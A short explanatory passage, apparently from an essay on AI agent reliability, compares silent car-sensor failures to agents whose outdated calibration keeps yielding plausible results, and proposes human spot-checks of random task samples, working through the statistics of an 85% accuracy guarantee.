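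Vehicles can have the same problem with their sensors. A car can easily detect that a radar has lost power, but a camera facing low sun still sends images, and Tesla's visibility software sometimes missed such problems. Similarly, an agent with an outdated correction or cutoff keeps producing believable numbers. The pessimistic agent can also fail this way. If its set of world models doesn't include the true one, it still calculates a worst case, but only from incorrect models.

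Engineers can check a camera against a radar or a known object. The closest equivalent for an agent is to have a person check a random sample of its finished tasks, including those where it didn't ask for help. If the 85% guarantee still held, a sample of 100 would usually contain between 81 and 89 correct results, so only 76 correct would be a strong hint that something had changed. But this check finds the problem only after some tasks have gone wrong, which is too late for the backups.
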